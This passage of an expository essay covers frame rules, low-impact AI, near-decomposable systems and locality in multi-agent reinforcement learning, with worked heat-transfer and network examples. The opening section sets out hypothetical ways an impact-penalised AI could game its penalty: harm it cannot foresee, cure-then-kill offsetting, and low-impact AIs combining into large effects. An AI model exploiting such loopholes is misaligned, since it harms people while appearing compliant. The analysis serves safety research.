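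The probabilities in R are the AI's own estimates, so the penalty depends on what the AI can foresee. *Low impact* asks whether an AI could then release poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. A variable for the total number of deaths would prevent this, if someone included it. A better forecaster would also foresee more of its own effects, and might find that an apparently trivial choice determines next week's storm. An AI with a coarse weather model, such as Pangu-Weather with its 24-hour steps, would tend to miss this. If weather cannot be predicted more than two or three weeks ahead, chaos helps the proposal, because no AI could foresee such effects beyond that limit and the penalty would not count them.

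Unlike the frame rule, a penalty on outcomes also permits an agent to change something and then restore it. *Low impact* describes an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to return the death rate to its previous level. In separation logic, a command that changed a cell in the frame and then restored it would fault in the small heap, which lacks that cell, so no true triple for that heap would permit it.

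Low impact also does not carry over from one AI to many, whereas combinations of local commands are local. Armstrong and Levinstein make use of this in an example where an asteroid is heading for Earth. One AI calculates the horizontal aim of a laser and another the vertical aim, each assuming that the other is off. If only one were on, the laser would miss and that AI would have little impact, but together they deflect the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could also do great harm in this way. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and outputs, but call this a patch for a particular problem.

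They also encountered a version of Fodor's difficulty. They wanted an AI to learn what low impact means while another AI is off, then apply the concept when the other is on. But the concept "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also fits every case in which the other AI is off. They found no easy way to exclude it in favour of a more natural concept.

A later review, *Low impact agency* (2023), divides the problem into three parts that are still unsolved: which world to compare with, which changes matter, and how to predict them. It acknowledges that coarse variables alone are not enough, because chaotic effects can change those too, and concludes that an agent should consider only its predictable impact.

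### Which frame rules survive

For the complete physical state of the world, an exact frame rule holds only for places that light cannot reach before the act ends. Everywhere else, gravity alone breaks the rule, even without chaos. Lenman argues that tiny differences in position can grow into differences in who exists, so we cannot save the rule by ignoring them. Fodor's argument shows that any rule that survives depends on how we choose to describe the world, though it does not refute any rule by itself.

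A rule about chosen variables can still be exact if something corrects small disturbances before they add up. Moving a book shifts the electrons in every memory chip on Earth very slightly, but a bit that is 1 stays 1 because the chip keeps restoring its charge. Rowhammer occurs when the disturbance is too large for the chip to correct. Similarly, an unnoticeable change in the air does not alter a company's bank balance, which changes only when someone makes a payment.

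Nothing corrects the path of a storm after a small disturbance. For variables like this, only probabilities can be in the frame, and only if the act leaves them unchanged. This condition plausibly holds for a butterfly's effect on the frequency of tornadoes, but not for an act with a systematic effect, such as burning enough coal to warm the climate or publishing a page designed to turn readers against someone. As in the frame rule for random state, the act must also not make the variable depend on something else of interest.

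## Heat in a divided building: locality that holds approximately and for a time

In much of the world, a change in one part of a system reaches the next part so weakly that people can ignore it for a while. Such systems lie between a bank balance, which small disturbances do not alter, and a storm, whose path they eventually change. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, called a system nearly decomposable if its variables interact strongly within each part and weakly between parts.

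In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) proved a theorem about such systems and illustrated it with a building. No heat passes through the building's outside walls. The walls between rooms are good insulators, but thin partitions divide each room into several cubicles.

### Two rooms and four cubicles

Suppose the building has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. A1 faces B1 across the wall, and A2 faces B2. The table gives the hourly rate of heat exchange between each pair of cubicles. A rate of 1 means that a cubicle one degree cooler than its neighbour warms at one degree per hour.

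| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

All four cubicles start at the same temperature, and then someone heats A1 by 10 degrees. In the frame rule's terms, the heating is the action, room A is the small state and room B is the frame.

Exchange between A1 and A2 does not alter room A's average, so only the wall matters for the averages. These start 5 degrees apart. For each degree of difference, A cools by 0.01 degrees per hour and B warms by the same amount, so the gap shrinks at a rate of 0.02 per hour. After t hours, B's average has risen by

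> 2.5(1 − e^(−0.02t)) degrees.

The individual cubicles are then this many degrees above their starting temperature:

| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 5.62 | 4.28 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2 hours | 4.99 | 4.81 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 hours | 4.55 | 4.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 100 hours | 2.84 | 2.84 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Eventually | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The temperature difference between A1 and A2 halves about every 21 minutes, while the difference between the rooms halves about every 35 hours. For the first two hours, someone who can tolerate an error of 0.1 degrees can treat room B as unaffected. After a hundred hours, B has received most of the heat it will ever get.

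Ando and Simon showed that one can represent any nearly decomposable system of this kind as a combination of two simpler ones. The first, in which the parts are completely independent, describes the short run. The second, which has a single variable for each part, such as a room's average temperature, describes the long run. Over long periods, the parts therefore affect each other only through these aggregates. If someone had heated A1 and A2 by 5 degrees each, instead of A1 by 10, B's average would have risen exactly as it did. After four hours, the two cases would differ by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree in any cubicle in B.

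The theorem describes what happens as the links between parts approach zero, but it does not give the number of hours available in a particular building. If the wall's rate were 0.1 instead of 0.01, there would be no useful period in which to treat the rooms as separate, because room B would exceed the 0.1-degree tolerance after 12 minutes, before the difference between A1 and A2 had halved.

### A frame rule with a tolerance and a time limit

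The building suggests an approximate frame rule. The version below is new and does not come from the literature on separation logic or near decomposability.

Let Qₜ describe the small part at time t, and Rₜ the frame, as each would be if nothing passed between them. Write Q ± ε for an assertion that is true of any state within ε of one that satisfies Q. The rule is then:

> From {P} C {Qₜ}, we can infer {P * R} C {(Qₜ ± ε) * (Rₜ ± ε)} for every time t up to T, provided that adding the frame R does not make C fault and that the interaction between the two parts shifts each by at most ε until T.

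The usual condition on variables still applies. If ε is zero and there is no time limit, the conclusion is the same as in the exact frame rule, except that the frame may also change by itself.

In the building, a tolerance of ε = 0.1 degrees gives a time T of about two hours. A push to the online shop's repository fits the same pattern, where ε is zero and T is the time until the tests finish.

The rule is easy to justify because its proviso contains almost everything in its conclusion. Finding ε and T without working out every action separately is harder. In the building, if facing cubicles never differ by more than D degrees, the wall cannot shift any cubicle by more than 0.01 × D × t degrees in t hours. This simple bound holds whatever people do with the heat inside room A, so one proof covers a whole class of actions, as it does for memory commands. With D = 10, the bound guarantees a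 tolerance of 0.1 degrees for one hour. The tolerance actually holds for two hours because A1 soon shares its heat with A2, which roughly halves the difference across the wall.

The bound also means that the approximate rule cannot allow every frame. If room B contains a kiln and is 100 degrees hotter than room A, the guarantee lasts only six minutes. The number of frames is limited too, because their errors can add up. If cubicle A1 had walls of this kind to 50 rooms, each 10 degrees cooler, it could lose heat to all of them at once, and its predicted temperature would be reliable for little more than a minute.

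### How errors add up

A sequence of exactly local commands is itself local, however long it is, but approximate locality weakens as commands accumulate. Suppose someone heats A1 by 10 degrees every hour. Each time, room B warms by about 0.05 degrees within the hour. After ten hours, B's average has risen by 2.57 degrees, more than five times the sum of those one-hour increases, because heat from earlier hours is still coming through the wall. A test that stopped after an hour would have measured each action's effect in that hour correctly but missed most of the total.

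What happens to old errors matters as much as the size of new ones. Suppose each action adds an error of ε, and by the next action any existing error has been multiplied by q. After n actions the total is

> ε(1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.05, ten actions give:

| What happens to an error between actions | q | Total error after ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| It halves | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| It stays the same | 1 | 0.5 |
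| It doubles | 2 | 51 |

In the first case the total never exceeds 0.1, so the approximate rule can hold indefinitely. A thermostat in room B would limit the total in this way, as a memory chip's refresh does. The third case is chaos, where making ε tiny delays the failure but doesn't prevent it.

Independent errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative partly cancel. A hundred such errors of 0.05 typically add up to about 0.5, compared with 5 if they all have the same sign. The heater's errors all have the same sign, as do those of many agents that each take slightly more than their share of a common budget.

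### Influence that fades with distance

In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) study approximate locality in large networks of agents that learn from rewards. An agent's next state depends only on its own action, its own state and its neighbours' states. In one of their examples, an epidemic spreads through a network, and each agent chooses control measures such as a level of vaccination.

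Let Qᵢ(z) be the total reward that agent i can expect if the network starts in situation z, which includes every agent's state and first action. (This Q is a number, not a postcondition.) A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its full value, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Now take two starting situations, z and z′, that are identical for every agent within κ links of agent i but may differ anywhere else. The exponential decay property is

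> |Qᵢ(z) − Qᵢ(z′)| ≤ cρ^(κ+1),

where c is a constant and ρ is less than 1.

Qu and his co-authors proved that this holds with ρ = γ whenever rewards have an upper limit r. A change more than κ links away needs at least κ + 1 steps to reach agent i. From then on, it can affect the agent's reward by at most r per step, so its discounted total effect is at most rγ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ).

The property makes planning far easier. With 100 agents in a row, each with two states and two actions, a full table of Qᵢ has 4¹⁰⁰ entries, while a table that covers only agent i and its two immediate neighbours has 64.

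However, this version of the property is a weaker claim about the world than it looks. The distant change may reach agent i at full strength, and it counts for little only because the agent discounts future rewards. An agent with γ = 0.99 would have to consider others up to about 458 links away to bring the error down to 1 per cent of the largest possible total reward.

A later paper removes discounting and looks at average reward over the long run. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, measure how strongly agent j influences agent i by a number Cᵢⱼ. This is the most that a change in j's state can alter the probability of any event in i's next state. For an agent's influence on itself, Cᵢᵢ also covers changes in its own action. The decay property holds if, for every agent i,

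> Cᵢ₁ + Cᵢ₂ + … + Cᵢₙ ≤ ρ < 1.

Suppose each agent in a row has an influence of 0.4 on itself and 0.2 on each neighbour, so the sum is at most 0.8. A change more than ten links from agent i leaves the probabilities for i's state exactly the same for ten steps. After that, the probabilities differ by at most 0.8ᵗ at step t, which is about 9 percentage points at step 11 and 1 point at step 20. The approximate frame rule therefore holds with a tolerance of zero for ten steps and a shrinking tolerance afterwards.

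The building does not meet the corresponding condition. Each cubicle's next temperature is a weighted average of the current temperatures, and the weights add up to exactly 1 because no heat leaves the building, so the disturbance spreads but never disappears. If some heat escaped through the outside walls, the weights would add up to less than 1 and the disturbance would die away.

Qu and colleagues also generated random networks of ten agents in a row and found that decay was common. This is encouraging, but engineers do not connect real systems at random.

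### Agents that react sharply

The 2020 condition assumes worst-case behavior by the agents. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) separates two routes by which one agent's state can influence another's. The influence can pass directly through the environment, or it can pass through an agent's policy, when a change in state leads the agent to act differently and that action affects another agent.

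In their example, agent 2's next state copies agent 1's last action, so the worst-case influence of that action is 1, the highest possible. But if a change in agent 1's state alters its choice of action by at most 10 percentage points, the influence of agent 1's state on agent 2 is at most 0.1. If the change always leads agent 1 to choose a different action, the influence is 1.

Agents' reactions can also create links missing from a diagram of the environment. If agent k's action affects j, and k responds to i's state, then i influences j even if i and j are not neighbours. Mapping a network of AI agents therefore requires knowing what each agent reads as well as what it can change.

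Chakraborty and colleagues replace the sum for each agent with a less strict test on the whole table of influences. Suppose two agents each have an influence of 0.6 on themselves, and agent 1 also has an influence of 0.6 on agent 2, but agent 2 has none on agent 1. The influences on agent 2 add up to 1.2, which fails the 2020 condition. The pair passes the new test because influence between them runs only one way. The bound on agent 1's influence on agent 2 after t steps is t × 0.6ᵗ, which rises to 0.72 at the second step and falls to 0.06 by the tenth.

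The test can also greatly improve the estimate for agents that discount the future. In another of their examples, where γ = 0.99 and influence halves at each step, it cuts the estimated neighbourhood needed for an error of 0.01 from about 458 links to 7.

A designer can weaken agents' reactions by making their choices more random. This strengthens the guarantee of locality, but the agents then pick their best action less often. If their choices are nearly deterministic, the guarantee can fail.

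How far each agent looks also matters. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) allows an agent's policy to depend on others up to m links away. A change can then travel m + 1 links per step, and the guaranteed decay rate becomes γ^(1/(m+1)). With γ = 0.9, keeping the error to 1 per cent takes a neighbourhood of about 44 links if each agent reacts only to its own state, and about 219 if each looks four links away. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) likewise finds that differences spread faster when agents' policies depend on their neighbours.

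### Summarising the rest of the world

Sometimes the outside influence is too strong to ignore, but a short summary of it is enough. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) uses the example of a waiter to introduce influence-based abstraction. The waiter needs to know how long a dish will take, but not how the cook prepares it.

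Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, apply the method to a rover on another planet. A satellite sometimes sends the rover a route plan, which makes its next step more likely to succeed. The satellite also has to manage its battery and may be helping other rovers. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a local state that includes everything that directly affects the rover's observations and rewards. Here it consists of the rover's position and whether it has a plan.
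2. Identify the outside variables that act directly on the local state. The only one is the satellite's decision to send a plan or not.
3. Work out the probability of that decision, given the parts of the local history that help predict it. Here these are the times at which plans have arrived so far.

The rover can then ignore the battery and the other rovers. Oliehoek and colleagues proved that an agent does as well planning with such a local model as with a model of the whole world. The local state does not have to be a region of space. In another example, where two robots search a house for a lost object, each robot's local state includes whether either of them has found it.

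Unlike the frame in the exact frame rule, the world outside the rover keeps changing and affecting the rover, but it affects the rover only through one probability. Similarly, in Ando and Simon's building, one room's long-run effect on the other depends only on the first room's average temperature.

The exact summary is usually too expensive to compute. After 20 steps there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories of whether a plan arrived, and each may need its own probability. Congeduti and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the probabilities. They prove that the resulting loss of total reward is at most

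> 2h²|R| × (the largest error in the estimated probabilities),

where h is the number of steps and |R| is the largest reward or penalty in one step. The error is the sum of the differences over all outcomes, so an estimate of 70.5 per cent instead of 70 per cent for a yes-or-no event is an error of 0.01. If |R| is 1, a ten-step task with this error loses at most 2, out of a largest possible loss of 20. For 100 steps the bound is 200, which is the largest loss possible, so it guarantees nothing.

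The bound grows with the square of the number of steps because each step adds an error and each error can affect all later rewards. It describes the worst case, and in the researchers' experiments the network's test error predicted the actual loss well. But the result gives no reason to trust a summary over a long task just because it worked in a short one.

The summary also requires the other agents' policies to stay fixed, though those policies can respond to events in complicated ways. If an engineer reprograms the satellite to save power, the rover's probabilities are out of date, even though its local state hasn't changed. Newer work such as *Latent Perspective-Taking via a Schrödinger Bridge in Influence-Augmented Local Models* (2026) still starts from the same division into local state, outside influences and everything else.

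### When influence does not fade

The simplest reason decay fails is strong coupling. Suppose each agent in a row copies its left neighbour's state at every step, and the first agent never changes by itself. If someone changes the first agent, the hundredth changes 99 steps later, completely and permanently. Each agent's influences add up to exactly 1, so the 2020 condition narrowly fails.

Qu and colleagues give a different reason why decay cannot be guaranteed in general without discounting. They show that agents can face a version of the graph-colouring problem, in which neighbours must choose different colours. With three or more colours, no known method solves this efficiently for every network. In their construction, however, the agents ignore the current state when they choose, so a distant change has no lasting effect on any agent. This shows that a good joint plan can be hard to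 find even when each action's effects stay local.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) show this with two agents in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*. Each agent chooses a or b. They receive 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If each currently chooses a less than a third of the time, each does better by choosing b more often, so they settle on b and receive 1 instead of 2. A larger neighbourhood would not help, because both agents already see everything. Zhang and colleagues prove that a strong enough reward for varied choices can lead such agents to the best joint policy, but that policy is best for a goal that includes the extra reward.

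Long-range links are another problem, because decay depends on the number of links between agents, not on physical distance. In a ring of 1,000 agents, opposite agents are 500 links apart. If all of them also use one central service, no two are more than two links apart. If each agent has an influence of only 0.01 on the service, their influences add up to 10. Simon noticed something similar in the economy. Most industries interact strongly with only a few others, but household spending has strong links to nearly all of them, so he had to treat it as an exception.

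Many weak influences can also outweigh a few strong ones. Suppose every agent has three neighbours and the network branches without forming loops, so that the number of agents doubles with each extra link of distance. If each agent's influence falls by 10 per cent per link, the combined influence of the agents at a given distance grows by 80 per cent per link. One can ignore everyone beyond some distance only if each agent's influence falls by more than half per link.

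Thresholds can turn a small change into a large one, as happened with Cloudflare's oversized configuration file. Suppose room B is a cold store at 4.97 degrees, with an alarm that sounds at 5 degrees, when someone heats A1. The alarm sounds after about 36 minutes, and the staff may throw away the stock. The temperature is still well within the tolerance of 0.1 degrees, but the statement "the alarm is silent" has become false.

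The approximate rule can still protect such a fact if the frame starts far enough from the threshold. At 4.8 degrees, a rise of 0.1 leaves the alarm silent, so the fact holds for the full two hours. If people in room A keep using the heater, the margin has to cover the total rise from all their actions, including the rise from heat that has not yet come through the wall.
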